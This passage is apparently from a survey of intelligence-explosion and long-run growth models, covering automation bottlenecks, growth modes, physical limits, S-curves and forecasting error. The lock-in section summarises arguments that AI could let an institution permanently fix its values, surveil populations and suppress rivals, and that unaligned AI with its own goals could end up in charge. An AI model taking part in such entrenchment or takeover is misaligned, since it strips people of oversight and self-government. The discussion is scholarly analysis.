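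Some tasks may also resist automation. Tadepalli replaces the single workforce of the standard model with a range of research tasks, all of which are necessary to some degree. AI can do some of them, and people must do the rest. The human tasks set a ceiling on total research output, even with unlimited AI labour. The table gives that ceiling as a multiple of what the human researchers could do alone. The middle column uses Tadepalli's main assumption about how far tasks can substitute for one another, an elasticity of 0.61. The last column shows the ceiling if they cannot substitute at all.

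| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling with some substitution | Ceiling with none |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6 times | 2 times |
| 90% | about 370 times | 10 times |
| 99% | about 134,000 times | 100 times |

The ceiling keeps rising as long as AI keeps taking over tasks, so a bottleneck need not stop an explosion if automation is fast enough. Davidson and his co-authors reached a similar conclusion with a different model. But automation alone is not enough. If AI can do more kinds of work but needs as much computing power to run as before, the same computing power has to cover more tasks, and the total amount of AI labour does not grow. Tadepalli shows that an explosion requires both the share of tasks AI can do and its efficiency to grow fast enough, and that faster growth in one cannot make up for slow growth in the other.

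He estimates the returns on each, and both have to exceed 1. Efficiency scores 1.07, as above, and the spread of automation scores 3.45, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22. Both exceed 1 in 49% of his 200,000 random draws of the uncertain inputs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The efficiency score is the lower of the two in 80% of the draws, and he calculates that knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome.

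The figure for automation rests on bold assumptions. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task below a certain length and none above it, and takes the growth of that length from METR's time horizons. Each doubling of the time horizon then automates about 60% of the remaining human work. At the pace of recent years, that would cut the human share of research by more than 90% a year. Ratings from Anthropic, described below, imply that AI is taking over the work much more slowly. One reason may be that METR's main measure requires AI to succeed at a task only half the time, which is not reliable enough for a company to stop supervising the AI.

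Limits on data and time could also slow AI research. Chan and colleagues note that the supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress beyond 2028. AI can generate its own practice material in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but in biology it may need slow experiments. The largest training runs take three months or more, and Ord's generation-time limit applies to any loop that has to wait for them. Companies can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how much a model can be improved this way.

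### Automation of the whole economy

Other economists and AI researchers expect the largest effects to come from AI doing ordinary work. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, note that a society can use its output to make more machines and buildings, but not more workers. AI that can replace human labour would remove this limit. Doubling the machines, buildings and AI workers would double output, and the extra researchers among those workers would also produce new ideas. In the standard models of growth through research, these two effects together make growth faster than exponential.

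Growth could be very fast even without new ideas. Suppose that an AI worker, with its share of chips, power stations and equipment, costs as much as it produces in two years, and that society reinvests 40% of output. The stock of such workers then grows by 20% a year and doubles in just under four years, close to the four-year doubling in Christiano's test.

Erdil and Matthew Barnett later argued, in a 2025 essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, that most of AI's economic value would come from broad automation of this kind rather than from automated research. Trammell and Korinek partly support this view in a review of the economics, finding that fully automating production would by itself sharply raise growth, whereas automating research would speed up that increase but might not cause it alone.

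The two kinds of loop can also reinforce each other. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field help researchers in others, and higher output pays for more research. In the paper's simulation, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of research in other fields, and growth reaches a singularity within six years. A software loop too weak to explode by itself could therefore do so with help from the rest of the economy.

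Part of this wider loop is already running inside AI companies, where better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column on the same model, reports that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. The loop is much harder to see in the economy as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, they expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years.

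Physical expansion also faces limits that software does not. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Money could also run short. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. If spending grew fourfold a year, it would be about a thousand times as large after five years. Falling chip prices slow the growth in spending, but it cannot outpace the economy for long unless AI makes the economy grow faster.

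In the gradual view, the boundary has no single date, because AI would transform some industries years before others. People could tell that growth had sped up but would disagree about when the old economy ended. After the transition, the economy might keep doubling every few years until it ran short of energy, land or materials.

### The case against any explosion

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that self-improvement will lead to any intelligence explosion. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that the hypothesis depends on an unusually strong claim, that growth will keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. He thinks such a claim needs correspondingly strong evidence, and that the published arguments do not provide it.

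Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that ideas get harder to find. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Thorstad adds that any process with many necessary parts tends to slow to the pace of the part that improves least. He also argues that intelligence may grow far more slowly than the resources behind it, as chess ratings did while computing power grew exponentially.

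Supporters of the software-led view already include the first of these points in their equation, as β. Bloom's figure shows that research gets harder, but it does not rule out that a growing supply of AI researchers could keep up. Thorstad's demand for evidence of sustained growth is harder to meet, because the equation treats λ and β as constant. Both are estimated from past data, and an explosion would carry AI far outside the range in which anyone has measured them.

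There are reasons to expect a spurt to fade. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent with a robot that helps to pick apples but can reach only so high. It clears the lower branches quickly, and progress then depends on people or on a taller robot. Some improvements also have low limits. If a program already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, its efficiency on that chip can at most double. And if a program has two steps of equal length, making one of them instantaneous only halves the total time.

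A test by METR fits this picture. It used a public contest in which volunteers try to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made the training 33 times as fast, and that each gain of one per cent had taken people roughly 16 hours of work, mostly on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models an already highly optimised version from March 2026 and up to $10,000 each to spend on improving it. The models made only small improvements. But people had already found the easiest improvements in this contest, so AI might do better on a problem that has received less attention.

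If Thorstad is right, recursive self-improvement creates no boundary. AI could still change the world a great deal, at a pace set by people, money and machines. Progress wouldn't necessarily reach a settled state either, since it can continue indefinitely even as it gets harder.

### Evidence from the AI companies in 2026

AI now does much of the work inside the companies that build it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote all its code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, report that AI's share of the code approved at Anthropic rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

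Anthropic also estimates what share of its research and development is completed by AI with only high-level human supervision. The estimate rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. According to Tadepalli, the company sorted the work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. It published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or use them in their own models.

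Such figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how fast research advances. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the company would complete projects only about 35% faster. Writing code is also only part of research. But the effect on progress could be larger if AI tries ideas that people would never have had time for.

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would accelerate even if the number of researchers and chips stayed the same, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They calculate that acceleration sustains itself if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

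Cunningham and colleagues compared this threshold with reports from Anthropic's staff. The company's best models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers estimated that it made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, while the threshold of 15% per point would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high, which would put the loop further below the threshold. But they also think the gain per point is increasing, so an average over the whole period may understate the current figure.

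The 15% threshold is uncertain. They calculated it by assuming that algorithms become three times as efficient each year and that research effort also triples. They also cite an estimate by Ho that algorithms improve tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the same 9% gain would exceed. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

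In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calculation "very loose" and a first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold but think newer systems are probably getting close.

AI companies hold most of the data that could narrow the disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. The researchers found no public data on how much the companies spend on running AI for their own research.

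## Proposed end states: steady growth, a plateau, a fixed order

The competing views of takeoff are mostly about how the world would cross a boundary, and much less about what it would settle into afterwards. Three things could settle: the rate of growth, the level of technology, and who holds power and by which values. One can be stable while another changes, though people tend to conflate them because they call a country stable when all three are calm. A government can fall in a year of ordinary growth, and Britain kept its monarchy and Parliament throughout the Industrial Revolution.

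### A faster but steady rate of growth

After a singularity the economy might double at a new constant pace, much faster than today's. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, described economic history as a series of such changes between growth modes, long periods in which the economy doubles at a roughly constant pace. He found three modes in 54 estimates of world output over two million years, and added the growth of animal brains as a forerunner. Most of the early output estimates come from estimates of population, since nearly everyone then lived close to subsistence.

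| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings under this mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | about 16 (of brain size) |
| Hunting and foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The bottom row looks wrong, because the world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years. In Hanson's model, the change from farming to industry is still only half complete. If x is the output that the old mode would produce alone and y the output of the new one, total output is

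(x^a + y^a)^(1/a).

The switch is abrupt when the parameter *a* is large and takes centuries when *a* is close to zero. The best fit gives 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with hunting for the same land and labour. It gives 0.094 for the change to industry, and Hanson suggests that farming and industry complemented each other.

Each mode doubled roughly 140 to 250 times as fast as the one before it. If the next speedup is as large, the doubling time will fall from 6.3 years to between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Hanson dated the change by assuming that the industrial mode will last for about as many doublings as earlier modes did. Depending on how he counted the doublings, the new mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996, or should arrive between 2067 and 2120.

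The range of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks is less certain than it looks, because it comes from only three ratios, one of which concerns brains, not economies. Even if Hanson is right to treat every transition as a random draw from the same distribution, a fourth draw has only a one in two chance of falling between the lowest and highest of the first three. The result also depends on how the modes combine. When Hanson simply added four exponentials, the model fitted the history almost as well, but the next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years. In the last version of the paper, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode with a doubling time of days.

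Twenty more years of data allow a modest test of the model. Its growth rate is a weighted average of the rates of the two modes, and the weights are equal at the halfway point in 2020, so output should have been doubling about every 12 or 13 years by then. World output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded research on long-run growth. Growth did not move towards the 6.3-year doubling time as quickly as the model predicts.

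David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, reads the same history as continuous super-exponential growth with no steady modes. Hanson's exponentials miss the data by 1.7% on average, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only two or three, so we would expect his to fit more closely.

Even if Hanson is right, steady growth on the far side would be brief. At one doubling every two weeks, a growth mode of ten doublings would end after 20 weeks. Hanson also considers a slower mode, which would double every two years and last forty years. That is twenty doublings, more than any mode has had so far. He thinks growth would very likely reach fundamental physical limits within a few decades at most.

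By Ord's theorem, an endless series of growth modes would be a singularity. If each mode had the same number of doublings as the last but went through them 150 times as fast, all the modes after the present one would together last less than a hundredth as long as the present one. Hanson calls such an infinite series "quite unreasonable to expect".

Economists have begun to doubt that growth is exponential even now. In *Non-Exponential Growth Theory*, Horii (2025) points out that the standard theories produce steady exponential growth only if each innovation benefits other innovations by exactly the right amount, and that detailed economic data do not support this. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by roughly the same amount each year, not by the same percentage,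 across countries and periods. If each year adds 2% of today's level, the growth rate is 2% now, 1% in 50 years and 0.5% in 150 years.

Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that the size of the yearly addition increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930 and was otherwise constant. On this account, history has something like growth modes, but the percentage growth rate gradually falls within each one.

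### The limit on how long growth can last

In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky worked out how long even today's growth could continue. At 2% a year, output doubles about every 35 years, and after 8,200 years it would be 1.02^8200, or about 3 × 10^70, times its present size. The Milky Way contains fewer than 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's world economy.

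Faster growth runs into the same limit sooner.

| Growth | Time for output to grow 10^70-fold |
|---|---|
| 2% a year | about 8,100 years |
| 10% a year | about 1,700 years |
| Doubling every year | about 230 years |
| Doubling every month | about 19 years |
| Doubling every two weeks | about 9 years |

Energy may set an earlier limit. Karnofsky cites a calculation that energy use growing at 2.3% a year would equal the Sun's total output within 1,400 years, and the output of all the stars in the galaxy within 2,500.

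He concludes from the first calculation that the world cannot go on as it is. Growth may slow down and stop, speed up until it meets the limits, or end in a catastrophe. He does not use the arithmetic to predict which of these will happen, and a deadline 8,200 years away has little bearing on this century. The table does show, however, that a growth explosion cannot lead to a permanently high growth rate, because faster growth has to end sooner.

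Counting all the atoms in the galaxy is generous, because nobody could collect them in time. The galaxy extends more than 100,000 light-years from its centre, and even light covers only 8,200 light-years in 8,200 years. Sandberg's cubic limit on expansion gives the rate at which settlers could reach new matter. If they spread outwards in every direction at a constant speed v, and matter is evenly distributed, the resources within their reach after t years are

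R = (4/3)πρv³t³,

where ρ is the amount of matter per unit of volume. Differentiating and dividing by R gives the percentage growth rate:

(1/R) dR/dt = 3/t.

Faster ships give the settlers more resources at every date but don't change the growth rate, which falls below 2% a year after 150 years and stays there. Each doubling of resources takes 26% of the time that has already passed, so a civilisation that has been expanding for 10,000 years needs another 2,600 years to double its resources. In practice the rate would be lower. The Milky Way is a flat disc, and settlers who had passed through its thickness would find new stars only along the plane of the disc, which reduces the rate to about 2/t.

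If output depends on resources and on how well people use them, its growth rate is the sum of the two growth rates. In year 1,000, an expanding civilisation growing at 2% a year would get 0.3 percentage points of that growth from new matter and would need the other 1.7 from doing more with each atom. By year 100,000, nearly all the growth would have to come from using matter better. Whether growth can continue for ever therefore depends mostly on knowledge rather than space.

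### S-curves and the height of the plateau

A plateau follows if knowledge also has a limit. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose list of milestones Kurzweil used, argues that the limit is close. *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (Modis, 2012) starts from the rule that every natural growth process that looks exponential is the beginning of an S-curve.

Modis estimates how much growth remains from the equation of the logistic curve. When such a curve has reached a fraction p of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early growth is too high by a fraction p/(1 − p). At 13% of the ceiling the gap is 15%, which he thinks anyone would notice, so a trend that still looks exponential should be below about 13% of its ceiling. He adds that nothing can have a serious impact on society before it reaches about 10% of its ceiling. Technologies that already matter but still look exponential would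 then be close to 10% of their ceilings, and in his examples at most a 14-fold increase remains.

The first half of this argument follows from the equation, but it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. A trend that still looks exponential could be at 10% of its limit or at a billionth of it. The second half, which sets the maximum, is weaker because it depends entirely on the comparison with young trees, and computers do not fit that comparison. Computers had already transformed offices by 1990, when a leading processor held about a million transistors, and processors had several billion by the time Modis wrote.

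His own examples show how hard it is to estimate a curve's ceiling from its early part. The S-curve he fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off this century at no more than about 10 billion people. When he used figures going back to the time of Christ, the ceiling was 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He also put the ceiling for internet use in the United States at 72% of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now go online.

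Kurzweil expects a new kind of computing to take over whenever an old one reaches its limits, so that one S-curve follows another. Modis accepts that this can happen, but replies that the small S-curves add up to a larger one, which also levels off. Nothing in the equation prevents a second large curve from following the first, however, and Modis allows for this when he suggests that a further S-curve might one day lift population above its present ceiling.

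He expects major milestones to come less often, with the next around 2033 and the ones after that around 2078 and 2146. An exponential curve fitted to the same list put the next milestone in 2009 and implied one every six days by 2022. The exponential forecast has failed, but that does not confirm his, because a curve of another shape could lie anywhere between the two.

### Kinds of ceiling

The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "technological maturity" for a state in which a civilisation has attained nearly all the capabilities that physics allows. An S-curve can also flatten before a civilisation reaches this state, if people exhaust one approach and don't find another.

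Ord lists six limits that an intelligence explosion might reach, most of them below maturity. The right-hand column adds what might raise each limit.

| Ceiling | Why progress would stop there | What might lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner needs experiments and cannot foresee chaotic events | Nothing |
| Intelligence per unit of resources | The solar system has one star out of some 200 billion in the galaxy | Slow expansion to other stars |
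| Type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of physical limits | A new kind of computer |
| Type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may make poor use of its computing power | A new kind of algorithm |
| Training data | Much knowledge, such as practical skill, is not written down | Experience and experiments |
| The first system | Flaws in the starting AI may stall it early | A different starting point |

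Only the top row describes a plateau that no discovery could end. The row below it allows growth at the falling rate of 3/t. In the other four rows, a civilisation could stop growing for centuries and then start again after one good idea. Its members could not easily tell which kind of ceiling they had reached, because a long run of failed attempts at improvement looks the same whether no improvement exists or nobody has thought of one.

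Modis adds a ceiling set by demand. He expects computing power to stop growing at least 25 powers of ten below Kurzweil's highest forecast because people will stop wanting more, just as they stopped wanting thinner pocket calculators. But companies have so far found uses for all the computing power they could buy. Demand is also an unreliable ceiling because a new use can revive it at any time.

The level at which AI stops improving matters as much as whether it stops. A plateau slightly above human level would leave a world that people could still understand, while one at the limits of physics would come only after an enormous amount of change.

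### Whether knowledge has a ceiling

The physicist David Deutsch rejects the idea of a final level. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) he argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid, with the right knowledge, and that every solution brings new problems. On his view, knowledge can grow without limit, and people will always be near the beginning of it. A technologically mature civilisation would be impossible, because nobody could ever have made nearly all the possible discoveries.

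Readers of Karnofsky's essay made a related objection. They argued that an economy produces value, and that a more creative society could get ever more value from the same atoms, just as a novel is worth more than its ink. Karnofsky replied in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* that 8,200 years of growth would still be too much to expect.

With a galaxy to work with, a civilisation could keep making new things for far longer than 8,200 years without repeating itself. A memory of B bits can be in 2^B different states, so even 300 bits allow more than 10^70 arrangements. But growth at a constant percentage also requires the best thing people can make to double in value every 35 years. If a finite amount of matter can take only finitely many distinct forms, one of them is the most valuable, and growth in value has to stop there or before.

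How absurd a 10^70-fold increase sounds also depends on what is being measured. It amounts to 233 doublings. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's well-being, as some economists assume, well-being would rise in 233 equal steps, which is a large increase but not an absurd one. A 10^70-fold increase in output is harder to defend, because each of those atoms would have to yield goods worth more than everything humanity now produces in a year.

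Deutsch's claim that discovery never ends is compatible with Karnofsky's that growth at 2% a year must, because a quantity can grow without limit while its percentage growth rate falls towards zero. A library that adds one original book a day has no final size, but after a thousand years it grows by only 0.1% a year. If civilisation keeps expanding, its total memory can grow as t³, so its stock of knowledge has no fixed ceiling either. Within a region of fixed size, however, the amount of knowledge that anyone can store is finite, so discovery can continue forever only if civilisation keeps expanding or discards old knowledge to make room for new.

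### A fixed order

The remaining proposed end state is political. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that advanced AI would make it possible to keep a society's values fixed for millions, and perhaps trillions, of years. They assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They consider an important feature of the future locked in once its wide range of possible outcomes has become much narrower. Examples include human extinction and a world in which every powerful group holds the same values and is very unlikely to change them.

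The paper argues that AGI could remove each of the causes that brought down past regimes. Foreign armies ended Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" after 12 years and the Aztec empire after about a century. Regimes also fell when leaders died and their successors wanted something else, or when soldiers and officials switched sides. New technology changed what people valued. Farming brought larger settlements and more acceptance of hierarchy, and the printing press helped spread Protestantism.

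The argument has four steps:

1. An institution can store its values exactly.
2. It can build AI systems that act on those values.
3. It can keep the systems from drifting away from them.
4. It can prevent anyone else from overthrowing it.

Storage is the easiest step. Later readers of a constitution have to guess what its drafters would have thought about a new case, but a stored AI mind could answer questions about that case. Comparing digital copies can also correct errors. If each copy of a stored digit has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a majority of three copies is wrong about once in 3,400 cases, a majority of five about once in 100,000, and a majority of eleven about once in two billion. These figures don't hold if one event damages all the copies, so the institution would keep them in many places.

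For the second step, the institution needs AI systems that reliably pursue the goals it gives them, and nobody yet knows how to build these. Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of this problem, because human-level systems would be enough and an institution without rivals could use slow, expensive methods to check them. If the problem remains unsolved, they expect AI systems with their own goals to end up in charge, rather than a return to ordinary politics.

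To prevent drift, the institution could regularly restore its systems to an earlier, well-tested state. For a hard case, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, describe the case to each in a different way, and let them discuss it. A very cautious institution could forbid research, even in philosophy, that might lead its systems to change their minds.

The last step assumes that the institution already dominates the world economically and militarily. Natural disasters would rarely threaten it, because it could spread its equipment over the Earth and later over other planets. It would have to watch other people closely enough to stop them from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or settling space outside its control. It could use as many loyal AI systems as it needed to watch them. The institution could still fall to a stronger alien civilisation,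 and it would end when usable energy ran out.

The paper argues only that lock-in is feasible. It presents the storage and defence steps as solid and the step about AI systems' goals as less certain. Leaving aliens aside, it gives better-than-even odds that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

They also give a reason to expect lock-in sooner or later. Suppose each year carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of entering a state that nobody can leave. The chance of lock-in is then 63% after 10,000 years and over 99% after 50,000. But this argument fails if the yearly chance falls quickly enough. If it halves every century, for instance because society gets better at avoiding irreversible mistakes, the chance that lock-in ever happens is only about 1.4%.

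In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, an essay published by Forethought in 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill disputes the common assumption that the effects of most decisions fade over time. He argues that early choices could last even without a single dominant institution. People who no longer aged could keep power indefinitely. Societies could design new minds, human or artificial, to hold particular values. Whoever first settled a distant star system might be able to defend it against all later arrivals, which would make the initial division of space permanent.

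### Competition, drift and discovery

If no power dominates, competition can undo any fixed set of values. If one group grows 0.1% a year faster than another because its values make it more willing to invest, its size relative to the other will increase about 22,000-fold over 10,000 years. Finnveden and colleagues reply that AI systems might be equally good at gathering resources whatever their final goals, so that no set of values has an advantage. Even then, groups that choose to spend less and invest more would keep their advantage.

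The limit on expansion weakens competition in the long run. If two groups expand in different directions and one moves 10% faster, it ends up with about 1.33 times as much space (1.1³), and the ratio stays constant rather than growing. Small differences in values therefore matter greatly during exponential growth but much less once growth depends on reaching new territory, provided that each group can hold what it has settled.

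Distance also makes it harder to keep a single order. A message to a colony 1,000 light-years away takes 1,000 years to arrive, and a reply takes another 1,000, so a central authority could not stop a rebellion or correct a misunderstanding in time. Finnveden and colleagues themselves give an example in which several independent groups set out in different directions and can never again act together, which locks in division rather than a common set of values.

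Perfect storage does not prevent another kind of drift, in which the words of a rule stay the same while the world they describe changes. Suppose an institution is permanently committed to preserving democracy, and people later learn to copy minds. Either a person with a million copies gets a million votes, or most of those copies get none. The founders never considered this case, and newly started copies of their minds might disagree about it. The institution could ban copying minds, but each ban of this kind gives up some of the growth that the new technology would have brought.

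At technological maturity, no new inventions remain to cause this trouble. Before then, an institution that wants no surprises can halt research, but it would never learn about dangers that further research would have revealed. If it stopped too early, it would also be unable to leave the Earth before the Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in a few billion years. If discovery has no end, as Deutsch thinks, the problem is permanent, because no ruler can ever be sure that the next discovery will not upset the order.

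Karnofsky relies on lock-in for his claim that this may be the most important century in history, but in *Weak point in “most important century”* he calls his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and mentions criticism from *Overcoming Bias*. No past society comes close to testing the idea. The regimes that fell all depended on human supporters, who could age, die or change sides, so their failure is weak evidence against an order run by machines. The argument for lock-in is equally untested, since it consists of reasons why each known cause of change could be removed and cannot cover causes nobody has thought of.

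Alexander Panov, whose list of revolutions gave Korotayev his second hyperbola, wrote about "post-singular civilisations", which have survived the point where the acceleration of their history had to end. He expects them to have learned restraint, because a civilisation whose weapons improve faster than its self-control destroys itself. The survivors would therefore have similar values without anyone imposing them. But a civilisation under an efficient tyranny might also avoid destroying itself, and astronomers have found no civilisations of either kind.

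### Which kinds of stability can go together

If output grows at a constant rate above zero, technology or resources must keep increasing. Political upheaval can still occur, as it did throughout the farming era, when empires rose and fell while output kept doubling at roughly the same slow pace.

| What stays fixed | Can technology still change? | Can power and values still change? | How long could it last? |
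|---|---|---|---|
| A growth rate above zero | Yes, or resources must keep growing | Yes | About 8,000 years at 2%, far less at higher rates |
| The level of technology | No | Yes | No known limit, if the level is maturity |
| Power and values | Yes, if the rulers can judge new situations | Only in ways the order permits | Perhaps millions of years or more |

Technological maturity makes a fixed order easier to keep, but does not by itself create one. No new weapon would upset the balance of power, but alliances could still shift, people could change their minds, and a group could win followers for an old idea. Civilisation could also keep spreading outwards with the same tools.

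A fixed order leaves room for change in everything it does not cover. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a society could lock in a procedure, such as voting, and let its results vary forever. Values as specific as a religion or the wishes of one ruler leave less room for change, because more discoveries and arguments threaten them. Growth makes any order harder to maintain. If the economy doubled every two weeks, it would be 67 million times as large after a year, and rulers would have to apply year-old rules to a world they could not have imagined when the rules were made.

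It also matters whether technology matures before or after the political order becomes fixed. If technology matures first, whoever later fixes the political order can do so knowing what is possible. If power becomes fixed first, its holders decide how far technology goes, and they may stop it well short of what physics allows to stay in charge. A plateau caused by such a policy would last only as long as the policy did.

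## How far ahead growth models can forecast

Predicting when a singularity would happen, or when a plateau might follow it, requires extending a growth curve beyond its data. The shape of the curve determines how quickly a small error grows.

### How errors grow

Suppose an economy follows the exponential x = Ce^(gt), and a forecaster gets the growth rate g wrong by δ. The logarithm of the forecast is wrong by δt. With an expected rate of 3% and a true rate of 2%, the forecast is about 11% too high after 10 years, 65% too high after 50, and 2.7 times the true value after 100. The time an economy takes to grow by a given factor is inversely proportional to its growth rate, so a tenfold rise takes 115 years at 2% and 77 years at 3%. An error in the starting value C matters less, because overestimating today's economy by 10% makes the forecast for any later year 10% too high as well.

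For the hyperbola x = C/(t* − t), the riskiest number to estimate is t*, the date when growth reaches infinity. If the true date is δ years later than the forecaster's t*, the forecast is too high by a fraction δ/(t* − t). The table shows the effect of a five-year error.

| Time left until the forecast date | Forecast is too high by |
|---|---|
| 100 years | 5% |
| 50 years | 10% |
| 10 years | 50% |
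| 5 years | 100% |
| 1 year | 500% |
| 1 month | 6,000% |

If the true date is five years earlier instead, the real curve becomes infinite while the forecast still has five years to run.

Investors meet the same problem when they price shares. A common formula divides the yearly dividend by r − g, where r is investors' expected return and g is the dividend's growth rate. *Financial bubbles* (Sornette and Cauwels, 2014) gives the example of a share that pays 100 a year. If g is 4%, the share is worth 2,500 when r is 8% and 5,000 when r is 6%. If r were 4.1%, it would be worth 100,000. Any formula that divides by a small difference magnifies mistakes in this way.

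Historical data do little to fix the date at which a hyperbola reaches infinity, as the 1960 population forecast showed. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, uses a database that puts the uncertainty in world population at 5% for 1900 and 25% for 1700. If a hyperbola reaches infinity in 2026, moving that date by five years changes its population figure by 4% for 1900 and 1.5% for 1700, which is less than the uncertainty in both cases. Bellina and colleagues add that nobody should use the fitted values of their milestone model for long-range forecasts, because its smooth and stepped versions diverge as the date approaches.

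The ceiling K of a logistic curve is hard to estimate from early growth. At level A, the ratio of the curve to the exponential that matched its early growth is 1 − A/K, so at 1% of the ceiling the curve is only 1% below the exponential. Suppose some measure of technology now stands at 100. The table compares two logistic curves with an exponential with the same early growth rate.

| Early doubling times from now | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1 million | No ceiling |
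|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 750 | 800 | 800 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 3,190 | 3,200 |
| 10 | 9,100 | 93,000 | 102,000 |
| 15 | 9,970 | 766,000 | 3.3 million |

So far, the lower curve has never been more than 1% below the exponential, and the higher one never more than 0.01%. Someone measuring to within 5% could not tell that either ceiling existed, let alone that one was a hundred times as high as the other.

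Other evidence can sometimes reveal the ceiling. Sornette and Cauwels illustrate logistic growth with a pair of sheep on an island, whose descendants multiply until they run short of food. A farmer can't work out from the first few lambs how many sheep the island will support, but could estimate it from the amount of grass. If that estimate is right, a mistake about how fast sheep breed affects only when the flock reaches its final size. Similarly, people might calculate the height of a technological plateau from physics without knowing when the world will reach it. A settled far side could then be easier to forecast than the years leading up to it.

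### Doublings instead of years

If a forecaster misjudges an exponential growth rate by a tenth, the forecast will be off by one doubling, or a factor of two, after ten doublings. Ten doublings take 200 years if the economy doubles every 20 years, but only ten years if it doubles every year. In Hanson's fastest scenario, where the economy doubles every two weeks, ten doublings would take 20 weeks.

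The forecaster is equally skilled in all three cases, so foresight may be better measured in doublings than in years. If growth became twenty times as fast, people with the same skill could see only one-twentieth as many years ahead. The limit of their foresight would stay the same number of doublings away and move forward as time passed, though they might experience it as a wall across the future.

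Measuring the forecast horizon in doublings instead of years does not help near the singularity in a hyperbolic model. Each doubling takes half the remaining time, so the percentage error caused by a wrong singularity date also doubles. If the predicted date is five years too early, the forecast is 6% too high when 80 years remain until that date, and 100% too high four doublings later, when five years remain.

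Some forecasts still hold when the growth rate changes, because they depend on calendar time instead. A child born today will be ten in ten years however often the economy doubles, and a forecaster can count the voters of 2040 who are already alive.

### Roodman's simulated histories

In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) tried to measure how uncertain a forecast of accelerating growth should be. He fitted a curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In his preferred fit, the growth rate is roughly proportional to output raised to the power 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46%. The smooth version of the curve passes $500 trillion in 2037, up from an actual $74 trillion in 2019, and becomes infinite in 2047.

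Roodman then added random shocks that push output slightly up or down at every moment, using a kind of calculus that economists apply to share prices. Because growth depends on the size of output, an early shock can advance or delay everything that follows. He plotted twenty simulated histories that all start from the real output of 10,000 BCE. One reaches infinity by 3000 BCE, and others still have not by 5000 CE. The median date is 1527, with a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of more than 3,000 years.

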